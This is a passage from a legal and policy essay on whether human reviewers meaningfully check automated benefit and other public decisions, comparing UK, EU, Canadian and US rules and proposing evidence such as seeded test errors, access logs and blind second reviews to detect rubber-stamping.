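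The incentive to add a human reviewer is stronger in the EU, where the law generally prohibits significant decisions made by machine alone, so adding a reviewer can make an unlawful process lawful. Britain now allows many such decisions, so a reviewer there mainly spares an agency from having to provide the safeguards required for fully automated ones.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, with Articles 22A to 22D.

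Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on someone or affects them to a similar degree, as refusing a hardship payment would. If a decision is both, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about it and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

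Article 22B is stricter about sensitive information such as health data. An organisation may not leave a significant decision based even partly on such data to a machine unless the person has explicitly consented, or the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. If the software used the hospital letter about her son in the cleaner's file, the council would need to meet one of those conditions or involve a human meaningfully. If the software ignored the letter, the restriction might not apply, which gives vendors an unfortunate reason to build tools that ignore medical evidence.

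The Act does not define "meaningful", although anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a piece of draft guidance, gives more detail. A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
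- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- weigh the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement in the decision. The organisation should also record how the human took part.

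The benefits officer could have changed the recommendation before the letter went out, so he may satisfy the first three criteria. The council would have to show what training he had. Read literally, the last criterion covers only the data on which the decision was based. The software may not have used the hospital letter, in which case an officer could meet the criterion by checking the data it did use, without considering the hospital letter.

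Habitual agreement may also count against an agency. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO warned that year that decisions may in effect be solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The ICO also said reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system.

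None of this guidance binds a court, and the newest version, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice. ICO still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November.

Article 22D also lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A government could use this power to rule out one-click approval or to accept it.

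Different rules apply to the police and the intelligence services. The police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if a human meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore probably not count as entirely automated if an officer had an "approve" button, even if the officer always pressed it.

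### Can a place in a queue be an automated decision?

The cleaner waited five weeks before any human saw her file. Judicial review does little to help her with that delay, but data-protection law may do more. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), another part of the draft guidance, gives the example of a hospital system that predicts how urgently patients need care. If the hospital uses those predictions to triage patients without meaningful human involvement, the ICO treats the triage itself as automated decision-making.

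On that reasoning, the officer's later click would not defeat the tenant's claim, because the software had already made a decision about her. She would still have to show that the delay was significant. Five extra weeks would be trivial for some applicants but not for a tenant three months behind with her rent, and the ICO accepts that a decision can significantly affect one person and not another. If she showed this, the council should have told her about the sorting and let her contest it.

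### A score that counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by legislation that protects the person's interests. A public authority will usually need to rely on the legislative exception.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what happens when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to pay what they owe. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA about the data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

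The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice was also concerned that if only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

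*SCHUFA* makes Article 22 harder to avoid simply by placing a human at the end of the process. The Court did not specify how heavily that person must rely on the score, and the benefits officers' agreement rate of 97 per cent would not necessarily prove sufficient reliance. The case also involved two separate organisations, so a council that ran its own scoring tool could argue that it could explain the score itself and that the gap that worried the Court did not exist. British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account, but it does not bind them because the Court decided it after Brexit.

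Once a decision counts as automated, the person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but it could be sufficient to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

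For the cleaner, such an explanation might be that her score would have been 67, not 82, if the record had shown one change of address instead of two. That would help her correct the record, though it would not explain why the officer thought she had no need. The Court also held that a company cannot refuse simply by calling the information a trade secret. It must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which then balances the two sides' interests. This is more demanding than *Loomis*, where the company's weights stayed secret.

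Regulators can impose large fines when a company automates decisions without human review. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, whose system had suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber has appealed. Because the authority found the decisions to be fully automated, the case is a weaker guide to what happens when a company has a human reviewer who barely looks at them.

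### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act depend instead on what a system is for, so they can apply even when a human makes the final decision. The Act lists uses it treats as high-risk, including assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits. If the cleaner lived in Ireland, the list would probably cover her council's scoring tool.

Article 14 requires the company that provides such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the result. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisation must also tell people when it uses the system to make or assist a decision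 about them.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that only the provider has to enable awareness of automation bias, although the organisation using the system controls many causes of that bias. A court might hold that the council's duty to support its officers includes giving them enough time to read, but Article 26 does not expressly require this.

Article 86 would help the cleaner more directly. When an organisation bases a significant decision on a high-risk system's output, a person who believes the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She does not have to prove that the officer's involvement was meaningless.

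The Act still gives providers a reason to understate how much their tools influence decisions. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task. The exemption excludes systems that profile people, so it would not cover a tenant's risk score. But a provider might claim it for a tool that only summarises files, even though an omission from a summary can determine the outcome.

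Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26, for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for public authorities and their suppliers to comply for high-risk systems already in use before December 2027, unless a significant change to the design triggers the duties sooner |

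An authority that introduces a tool in November 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply, while one that introduces the same tool a month later would have to comply immediately. That gives authorities a reason to buy early, before a vendor has built in the required controls.

The amending regulation did not postpone Article 86, the right to an explanation, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But that right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Someone who asked for an explanation today would probably face the objection that no listed system is legally high-risk yet. The regulation also softened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now need only take measures to support that understanding.

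### Canada's levels of impact

The Treasury Board, a Canadian cabinet committee, introduced the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The directive applies to federal departments but not to local councils. It covers technology that assists an official's judgment as well as technology that replaces it, so keeping a human in the process does not exempt a department.

A department answers a questionnaire that places each system in one of four levels. Effects range from reversible and brief at level I to irreversible and perpetual at level IV. The system may make the final decision at levels I and II, but a human must make it at levels III and IV. The duty to explain also grows with the level. At the higher levels, the department must include an explanation when it refuses someone a benefit or service.

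The directive's design is more sensible than simply dividing decisions into human and machine ones, because its safeguards depend mainly on the possible harm. But departments assess their own systems and may underestimate that harm. Also, when the directive requires a human to make the final decision, it does not guarantee that the human will read the file.

People can also dispute whether a tool assists judgment at all. Canada's immigration department describes Chinook as a way of displaying information, which suggests that it falls outside the directive. That argument would be much harder to make for a language model that chooses which parts of an applicant's evidence an officer sees.

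### Homeland Security's human reviewers

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires American federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) lists among the safeguards an impact assessment, staff training, and a chance for affected people to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these safeguards.

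The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular use is not. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has done this for several tools, arguing that staff do not rely fully on the output. Froude, an analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, calls this a loophole. One example is a border surveillance tower that detects people and, DHS says, "merely alerts" agents. Froude answers that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go and whom they meet.

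Froude is right that relying fully on a system is the wrong test, because an output can be *a* principal basis for a decision alongside a human's own judgment. But she also says that people cannot judge independently once they have seen an AI's output. That goes too far, because it would make almost every output a principal basis, and the word "principal" requires some measure of how much the output mattered. DHS could provide such a measure for the towers by reporting how often agents go out without an alert and how often they ignore one.

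Her claim that DHS has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact also overstates the dispute. DHS classified 35 law-enforcement uses as high-impact for 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). An unofficial copy of DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* includes Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people in the field, among them.

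Other entries are harder to defend. FedScoop found that Customs and Border Protection first classed an identity tool for travellers as high-impact, then reversed the classification without giving a justification. It also deleted what it had written about managing the tool's risks. The underlying argument is older than M-25-21. Just Security reported that, under the previous administration's policy, DHS had rated some tools as not affecting rights because a human reviewed their output.

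### The rules compared

| Rules | Who is covered | What the reviewer must be able to do | What the person is told | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | People subject to significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Review the decision afterwards, if the person asks, and change it | Information about the decision and how to contest it | The ICO and the courts |
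| EU GDPR, Article 22 | People subject to solely automated decisions, including scores on which others draw strongly | Review the decision afterwards, if the person asks, and change it | How the system used her data to reach the result | National data-protection authorities and the courts |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 86 | People affected by high-risk systems, even if a human decides | Understand the system's limits and override it | That the organisation uses the system and, on request, its role in the decision | National authorities, and the EU's AI Office for some systems |
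| Canada's directive | Clients of federal departments whose systems make or assist decisions | Make the final decision at levels III and IV | An explanation that becomes fuller at higher levels | The Treasury Board and the departments themselves |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | People affected by federal AI whose output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Operate the system with adequate training | How to appeal | The agencies themselves, under the budget office |

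The two GDPR rows describe a review after the decision. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls this human *intervention* and distinguishes it from the earlier human *involvement* that takes a decision outside the rules on automated decision-making. A tenant refused by software alone can therefore demand that a person review the refusal. Article 22C gives the tenant no such right if an officer was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if the officer handled it badly.

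### Where judicial review fills the gap

Judicial review applies whether or not a human took part, and it can require more of the reviewer. An officer who fully understood the scoring tool and checked all the data it used might be meaningfully involved in the ICO's sense. His decision could still be unlawful if he ignored the hospital letter, because under *Peko-Wallsend* an official must consider the material facts, including those the software missed. Conversely, an officer who read every page but had no training in the software might fail the ICO's test and still have considered the case properly.

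Judicial review also covers simple rules that a computer applies. The ICO does not treat a system as making a decision if it only applies a rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The Australian software that cancelled jobseekers' payments after a third failure arguably only applied such a rule. A similar British system might fall outside Article 22C, but an agency that used it where Parliament had given the agency a discretion would still fetter that discretion.

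Executive directives have a different gap: the government writes them for its own departments, so they may give the public no right to sue. If a Canadian department assigns its tool too low an impact level, a person it refuses can still argue under *Vavilov* that the refusal was unjustified. An American stopped after an alert from a surveillance tower would usually have to rely on the Constitution or a statute instead of M-25-21.

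A court can also quash the refusal and send the application back, whereas a regulator can fine an organisation or order it to change its practices. The cleaner can use the statute and judicial review together. If the council denies that the refusal was solely automated, it must argue that the officer took a meaningful part, but its own log shows that he had the file open for ninety seconds and never opened the letter. If it concedes that he took no meaningful part, it should have given her the safeguards in Article 22C, but nobody told her that a score existed.

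## What evidence would reveal rubber-stamping across thousands of cases?

The council's log is good evidence about the cleaner's own file, but it does not show whether officers read the thousands of others. Anyone looking for a pattern would probably start with the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the officer's decision matches the software's recommendation. At the council it is 97 per cent, which looks like strong evidence of rubber-stamping.

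Suppose a tool recommends the wrong outcome in 50 of every 1,000 cases, and officers never override a correct recommendation. An officer who catches all 50 errors still agrees with the tool in 95 per cent of cases. One who catches half of them agrees in 97.5 per cent, and one who never checks the recommendations agrees in 100 per cent, only five percentage points more than the officer who catches every error.

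If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and *c* is the officer's catch rate (the share of those errors that he overrides), the agreement rate is

$$A = 1 - ec, \quad \text{so} \quad c = \frac{1 - A}{e}$$

If the council's officers agree with the tool in 97 per cent of cases, they catch every error when the tool is wrong in 3 per cent of cases, 60 per cent of errors when it is wrong in 5 per cent, and only 30 per cent when it is wrong in 10 per cent. The council can therefore learn little about the officers from the agreement rate unless it also knows how often the tool errs.

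Real officers also override correct recommendations, which makes the figure harder still to interpret:

| Officer | Errors caught, of 50 | Correct recommendations overridden, of 950 | Agreement rate | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Catches half | 25 | 0 | 97.5% | 25 |
| Never looks | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50 |
| Overrides one file in 20 at random | 2.5 on average | 47.5 on average | 95% | 95 on average |

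The last officer has the same agreement rate as the first but makes more mistakes than the one who never looks.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) suggests treating zero overrides, or overrides that seem random, as evidence that an official is not meaningfully overseeing a system. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the system errs. If it errs once in 1,000 cases, an official who decides 200 has an 82 per cent chance of never meeting an error, so the absence of overrides is very weak evidence. If it errs in 5 per cent of cases, the chance of meeting no errors in 200 is about 1 in 28,000.

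An average agreement rate can also combine two different practices. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example from recruitment, where a hiring manager may weigh up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but reject another candidate with a click because the score is low. Suppose the council's software recommends 600 payments and 400 refusals, and officers override 30 of the payments and none of the refusals. The overall agreement rate is 97 per cent, but the rate for refusals, which is the figure the cleaner would need, is 100 per cent.

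### Planting errors among the files

A council can measure the catch rate directly by using seeded test cases, which are files with a known wrong recommendation that it places among an officer's ordinary work. Suppose an officer receives 20 of them and approves every one. If he has the same chance *c* of catching each error, independently of the others, the probability that he misses all 20 is (1 − *c*)<sup>20</sup>. That probability is 5 per cent when

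$$c = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

If an officer misses all 20 errors, the 95 per cent upper bound on his true catch rate is about 14 per cent. An officer with a higher rate would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of missing them all, and one who catches half of such errors would do so about once in a million attempts. An officer who handles forty files a day gets through 2,400 in 60 working days, so the test would add less than 1 per cent to his work over that period.

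Twenty seeded cases are enough to find an officer who hardly ever looks, but not to rank colleagues. If an officer catches 10 of the 20, his true catch rate could plausibly be between 27 and 73 per cent. With only five seeded cases, an officer who misses them all could still have a catch rate of up to 45 per cent. An office can pool its officers' results to get a more precise average, but an average of 50 per cent might mean that half of them catch everything and the other half catch nothing.

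Choosing which errors to plant is difficult when the law gives officers discretion, because two careful people may reasonably disagree about a hardship payment. The council should plant mistakes that any competent officer would correct, such as a summary containing another tenant's bank balance or a recommendation that applies a cut-off the council has abolished. If the officer corrects the mistake, it should count as caught, even if he still refuses the payment.

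Some of the errors should be visible only in documents that the software did not process. *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, guidance from the regulator (the ICO) that predates the 2025 reforms, warns that a review may not be meaningful if reviewers can use only the data the system used. A test built entirely from that data would miss the failure in the cleaner's case.

An officer may miss a seeded error because he didn't read the file, because the error is hard to spot, or because he read everything and found the wrong recommendation persuasive. Giving the same files to colleagues without the recommendation would help separate these explanations. If the colleagues decide 18 of 20 files correctly and officers who see the recommendation decide only two correctly, the recommendation is probably suppressing the officers' judgment. The Los Angeles experiment with caseworkers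 used this kind of comparison.

Staff can also learn to recognise the test, because invented applicants may have no history with the council or because a manager whose bonus depends on the result may warn the team. An independent group could adapt old files and hold back the decision letters so that no real applicant is affected. If the council disciplines officers for missed errors, they may start overriding recommendations just in case, so it should also count how often they reject correct recommendations.

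Secret testing can feel like a trap, so the council should tell officers that it plants test cases, though not when. It should look first at results for the whole office, because a low catch rate among people who must decide forty files a day may be the fault of whoever set that quota.

### What logs can show

Logs are easier to obtain because many case systems already keep them. In Utah, for example, police apply for search warrants electronically, and the system records when a judge opens and approves each application. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, 2025) analysed more than 33,000 applications over three years. Judges approved 93 per cent at the first attempt and 98 per cent eventually. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one application in ten within 60 seconds of opening it.

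As with DACA, the high approval rate proves little by itself. Speed is more suggestive, although some applications are short and routine. The most informative finding, reported in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026), is that the correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it was "extremely weak". De Figueiredo inferred that many judges were giving applications only a perfunctory reading.

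A council could make the same comparison. Suppose two officers each average nine minutes a file. One spends three minutes on ten-page files and fifteen on fifty-page files, while the other spends nine minutes on both. Only the first officer's time varies with the length of the file. The comparison is imperfect because a fifty-page file may consist of standard forms. It is also harder to interpret when officers have summaries, since an officer may properly rely on a good one.

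Office-wide averages also hide differences between people. A review of the Utah study in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, highlights substantial disparities in how long individual judges took. A few long reviews can also raise the average enough to make a hurried office look careful. In earlier Utah data, reported in Utah Public Radio's *Data*, the average review took about eight minutes, although nearly 60 per cent took less than three.

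Time spent on the file was useful evidence in *Carrascalao* because the court could reconstruct one evening in detail. Recorded time is less reliable across thousands of files, because an officer may leave a file open during lunch or read a printout while the system shows the file as closed.

A record of which documents an officer opened is better evidence than time spent, particularly when it shows that he did *not* open something. If the hospital letter existed only as an attachment, the summary did not mention it, and nobody ever opened it, he almost certainly did not consider it. The council could rebut this by showing that the system displays attachments in a preview pane that it does not log, or that he discussed the letter with a colleague. A record that he opened the letter is much weaker evidence that he considered it, because he could have opened it without reading it. An officer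 who knows that auditors check these records can also open every document just to have it logged.

Repeated wording in decision letters is another possible sign, but similar cases deserve similar reasons, and even 15 months of unchanged drafts did not persuade the court in *Folau*. Repetition is also a less useful clue now that language models can word each applicant's letter differently. An auditor could remove the names from 50 letters and ask a colleague to match them to the files. If the colleague cannot, the reasons are probably generic. A successful match would show that the drafts fit the files, but the officers may still not have read them.

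Staff have reasonable objections to this monitoring. Recording which documents an officer opened in a case file is a modest intrusion, and it protects a careful officer whom an applicant accuses of ignoring evidence. Recording keystrokes or eye movements would be much more invasive and still wouldn't show what the officer was thinking. A council could review office-wide figures routinely and examine one person's log only after a specific complaint or a failed test.

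### Comparing views with and without the advice

If officers write down a provisional view before the software shows its recommendation, the council can see how often the recommendation changes their minds. Suppose they do this in 1,000 files, initially disagree with the software in 150, and adopt its recommendation in 145 of those. Some of these changes may be justified, because the recommendation may reflect something the officers missed. To check, a senior officer who does not know what the software recommended reviews the 150 files. She reaches the same result as the software in 60 and agrees with the officers' provisional view in the other 90. Since officers kept their provisional view in only 5 files, they abandoned a view that the senior officer shared in at least 85.

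The provisional view has to be genuine. An officer in a hurry can type "refuse, insufficient evidence" on every file, or wait to see whether a colleague gets the same recommendation. The software can also reveal its recommendation before the officer records a view, for instance by placing the file in a queue marked high-risk. Auditors should check whether the provisional views mention facts from the documents, and whether officers ever record one that disagrees with the tool.

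In a blind second review, another officer decides a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. This intrudes less on staff than tracking their movements, because it examines the quality of decisions, but it exposes applicants' medical and financial papers to another reader. Reviewing 200 files at 20 minutes each would take about 67 hours.

Such a review can supply the missing error rate. If the second officers find the recommendation wrong in 10 of the 200 files, the estimate is 5 per cent, and an agreement rate of 97 per cent implies a catch rate of about 60 per cent. But with a sample of only 200, the true error rate could plausibly lie between about 2 and 9 per cent, so officers might be catching anywhere from a third of the errors to all of them. Seeded cases measure the catch rate with far fewer files because every one contains an error.

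Second reviewers also make mistakes, and they may weigh hardship differently from the original officers. The council should therefore have two people review some of the files independently. If the two reviewers disagree with each other in 15 per cent of cases, a similar rate of disagreement with the original officers is not evidence that those officers failed to think.

An office would be hard to defend if its staff missed the planted errors, spent the same time on long files as on short ones, and abandoned good provisional views. It would be even harder to defend if outcomes also changed when the software changed, as in *Velesaca*.

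### What a claimant can obtain

The council holds nearly all this evidence, and some of it will not exist unless the council runs the tests. An English claimant relies mainly on the duty of candour to obtain it. As Sales explains, the duty covers even facts that harm the public body's case, and a court can order the body to pay costs if it does not comply.

Under the duty of candour, the council should disclose the log of the cleaner's own file. It may not have to disclose statistics about the whole office, because the duty covers facts relevant to the issues in the claim. If she argues only that the officer ignored her letter, the council can say that other tenants' files are irrelevant. She would do better to allege from the start that officers routinely approve recommendations without reading them, but she needs some basis for saying so. The duty also covers only what an authority knows.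 As Sales describes it, it would not require the council to create new evidence by planting 20 test cases.

Courts rarely order disclosure to fill the gap. Lord Bingham observed in *Tweed* (2006) that disclosure "can be costly, time-consuming, oppressive and unnecessary". According to Sales, judges have generally refused to let claimants look behind a public body's evidence unless something already suggests it may be inaccurate. Claimants are also seldom allowed to cross-examine witnesses. An official can therefore state in writing that officers consider every case individually, and a claimant without the logs will struggle to show otherwise. As in *Mehrara*, she may also have to explain why the logs matter before she has seen them.

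The three-month deadline makes this worse, because it runs from when the grounds for the claim first arose, even if she learns about the software later. A freedom of information request can take a month of that. If the council refuses, she will probably run out of time before anyone reviews the refusal. Campaigners who are not preparing a claim can wait. A Utah think tank obtained the earlier warrant data through a public records request.

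### The limit set by *R (A)*

Suppose she obtains all the evidence, and it shows that the office caught none of 20 seeded errors and that its tool is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. If the office catches no more than 14 per cent of the tool's errors, at least 43 wrong recommendations become decisions in every 1,000 cases. She might want a court to declare the whole process unlawful because it creates too great a risk of unfairness.

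The UK Supreme Court's *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021) makes that difficult. A man convicted of sexual offences against children challenged government guidance on when police should tell members of the public about such a person's past. The guidance reminded officers to consider asking the person for his views first. The man argued that it should have explained more fully when the law required them to ask. All five justices rejected his claim.

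The justices held that a policy is unlawful if it approves or encourages unlawful conduct by the people who follow it. A court compares the law's requirements with the policy's instructions. A policy may also be unlawful if a court can see at the outset that its requirements will lead officials to deal with a "material and identifiable number of cases" unlawfully. But an "unacceptable" risk of unfairness is not enough to make a policy unlawful. The justices thought that this test gave no standard for deciding which risks were acceptable, and would involve courts in matters that belong to the government and in statistical exercises for which they are poorly equipped. Knight and Moffett (2021), two barristers, note that the decision overruled a long line of Court of Appeal authority.

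A written instruction to approve recommendations without reading the file would still be unlawful, because officers would break the law by following it. A target of 300 decisions a day might also be unlawful if most files take ten minutes to read, because it leaves only 84 seconds for each decision in a seven-hour day. The hardest case is a council whose officers do not read everything, although its manual requires them to. Officers could follow that manual lawfully, so *R (A)* suggests that the manual is lawful, however bad the test results are.

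A claimant would have a better chance if she could identify a particular group whose cases must go wrong. If the software never processes attachments and the council forbids officers to open them, a court can see in advance that tenants whose evidence is in attachments will not get proper consideration. Evidence that five per cent of all cases go wrong does not identify whose cases are affected, and a court might well treat it as the kind of statistical risk that the justices refused to assess.

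*R (A)* limits challenges to policies but does not limit challenges to individual decisions. In *A v Secretary of State for The Home Department*, the justices confirmed that a person whom officials have treated unfairly is entitled to redress, whether or not a policy caused the unfairness. The cleaner could therefore use the office's test results as evidence about her own refusal. They would make it more likely that her officer did not read the file, and the unopened letter would link the pattern to her case. The results could also support a claim under Huq's version of the *Tameside* duty, because a council that knew its officers missed every planted error could hardly say it had reasonable grounds for relying on their review.

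### Asking the agency to explain itself

Lord Sales, one of the two judges who wrote *R (A)*, has since proposed other ways to make it easier for claimants to bring challenges. One is to apply the duty of candour earlier in challenges to automated systems. English law is unsettled on whether the duty already applies before a claim begins. His reason is that a claimant needs a judge's permission to proceed, and cannot show that she has an arguable case without knowing how the system works.

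Under this proposal, the cleaner would probably receive her log, her score and any error rates while she could still decide whether to sue. This would help her bring a good claim or avoid a hopeless one. Most of the council's reply would be the same for everybody, so a council worried about answering thousands of such letters could publish that part once. The proposal would help least where the council had measured nothing. If the council admitted that it did not know how often the tool was wrong, that would help an argument based on *Tameside*, but would not show that anyone had rubber-stamped her case.

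His second proposal addresses that problem better. If there are signs of a systemic fault, he would have courts consider shifting the burden to the public body to explain how the system operates and what outcomes it produces beyond the claimant's case. He compares this to other situations where courts expect whoever has the information to explain. In the Privy Council's *Abaco* case (2023), campaigners said that providing security for legal costs would end their claim, but did not say whether their supporters could pay. They lost the point because only they could have provided that information.

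The proposal depends on what counts as a sign of a systemic fault. A 97 per cent agreement rate should not be enough alone, since a reviewer who caught every error could agree with a good tool that often. But if courts demanded proof of how many of the tool's errors reviewers catch, claimants would need the evidence they were seeking in order to get it. A sensible threshold might be a high agreement rate plus something a good tool would not explain, such as reading times that do not vary with the length of the file. The council could easily respond with results from a test in which known errors were planted in the files.

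The council would have to explain the refusal, but if its account was plausible, the cleaner would still have to prove that the refusal was unlawful. This protects an agency with a good tool and careful staff. At present, an agency that avoids measuring its officers' performance has less to disclose than one that tests them. Shifting the burden to explain onto agencies would reduce that advantage.

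There is some tension with *R (A)*, because a judge deciding whether an explanation is adequate may end up asking how many missed errors are too many, which is close to the statistical exercise that the Supreme Court rejected. Sales urges caution about reviewing whole systems for unfairness. He suggests that courts could group similar claims or hear pilot cases, and mentions that systemic problems could be referred to an expert algorithm commission. A commission could estimate the catch rate and leave the court to decide the legal consequences.

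### Deference to agencies that audit

Under Caputo's proposal, American courts would reward agencies for testing their AI systems in advance. An agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system it relies on, recording its purpose, data, accuracy, known failures, monitoring and changes, and the dossier would become part of the record that a court reviews. If the agency met set auditing standards and obtained independent verification, the court would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable. Challengers could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as bias that the audit had missed, but not just by asserting that AI is untrustworthy.

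No court has adopted this, but it would spare claimants from guessing which documents exist and let an agency reuse one evaluation for thousands of decisions. Like the data in *Velesaca*, test results would also let claimants challenge an office without questioning its officials.

A court might presume too much from an audit of the software. For the earlier example of a tool that is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, the audit would report 95 per cent accuracy whether officers caught all 50 errors or none. If judges treated that audit as a reason to trust the final decisions, they could defer to a process in which nobody read the files. Caputo partly anticipates this. The dossier would state whether a human reviews every output and whether reviewers "empirically use their discretion", and random audits would look for approvals too fast to involve any checking.

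Those checks need to be stricter, because reading speeds and override rates can both mislead. An agency that wants deference for its officers' review should have to show what share of planted errors they catch under their normal workload. It should repeat the test when the tool changes, since officers who learned one version's weaknesses may not notice those of the next. A good result should not defeat a claimant who has evidence about her own case, because even officers who catch 95 per cent of errors may have missed the one in hers.

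Independent testing also matters because an organisation's own records may be falsified or incomplete. Brandes describes a survey of 100 practitioners in which some reported that colleagues had adjusted or falsified records kept for accountability. He also relies on research showing that a record written only by the organisation being audited cannot prove that nothing is missing. Caputo accepts that an agency's own auditors may share its blind spots, and proposes adding outside auditors, such as inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress.

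### What auditors and ombudsmen can add

GAO already plants test cases, though to look for fraud. Its investigators apply for subsidised health insurance in the names of invented people. GAO's *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports that the federal marketplace approved all four fictitious applicants for 2024. Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025) reports that 18 of the 20 fictitious applicants for 2025 had coverage as of September 2025, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month. GAO's tests for 2014 to 2016 had broadly similar results.

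A court could not have done this, because it has to wait for someone with a grievance to sue, and people who wrongly receive a subsidy do not. GAO needed no claimant or disclosure order, and it could return years later to see whether anything had improved. GAO warns that its results are illustrative and do not describe applicants in general. Likewise, the bound of 14 per cent applies only to errors like those in the test.

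These tests examined enrolment checks, not officials who review AI advice, and their aim was to find people who should not have been paid. An auditor concerned about the cleaner would instead submit applications from invented tenants who plainly qualify and arrange for the software to recommend refusal. Agencies have an obvious financial reason to look for wrongful payments but less reason to look for wrongful refusals, so an outside tester would be most useful for finding the refusals.

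An ombudsman can also trace a problem back through an organisation. The Australian ombudsman traced the unlawful jobseeker cancellations to the drafting of the amendment. A court hearing one jobseeker's claim would have had little reason to look beyond the cancellation. But an ombudsman's recommendations are generally not binding in the way a court order is, and neither an ombudsman nor an auditor can normally quash a refusal.

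They may not have the technical staff for this work either. *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2025) identifies a lack of expertise in the bodies that review automated decisions, along with poor transparency and gaps in regulation. Planting errors requires less expertise than analysing a model because the tester needs to know the benefit rules but not how the software works.

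Publishing the results would help claimants as well as managers. If an ombudsman reported that the council's officers had missed all 20 planted errors, the next tenant would have grounds to demand an explanation before her three months ran out. The council could no longer answer her simply by saying that its officers read every file, though the report would not prove that her officer had ignored her evidence.
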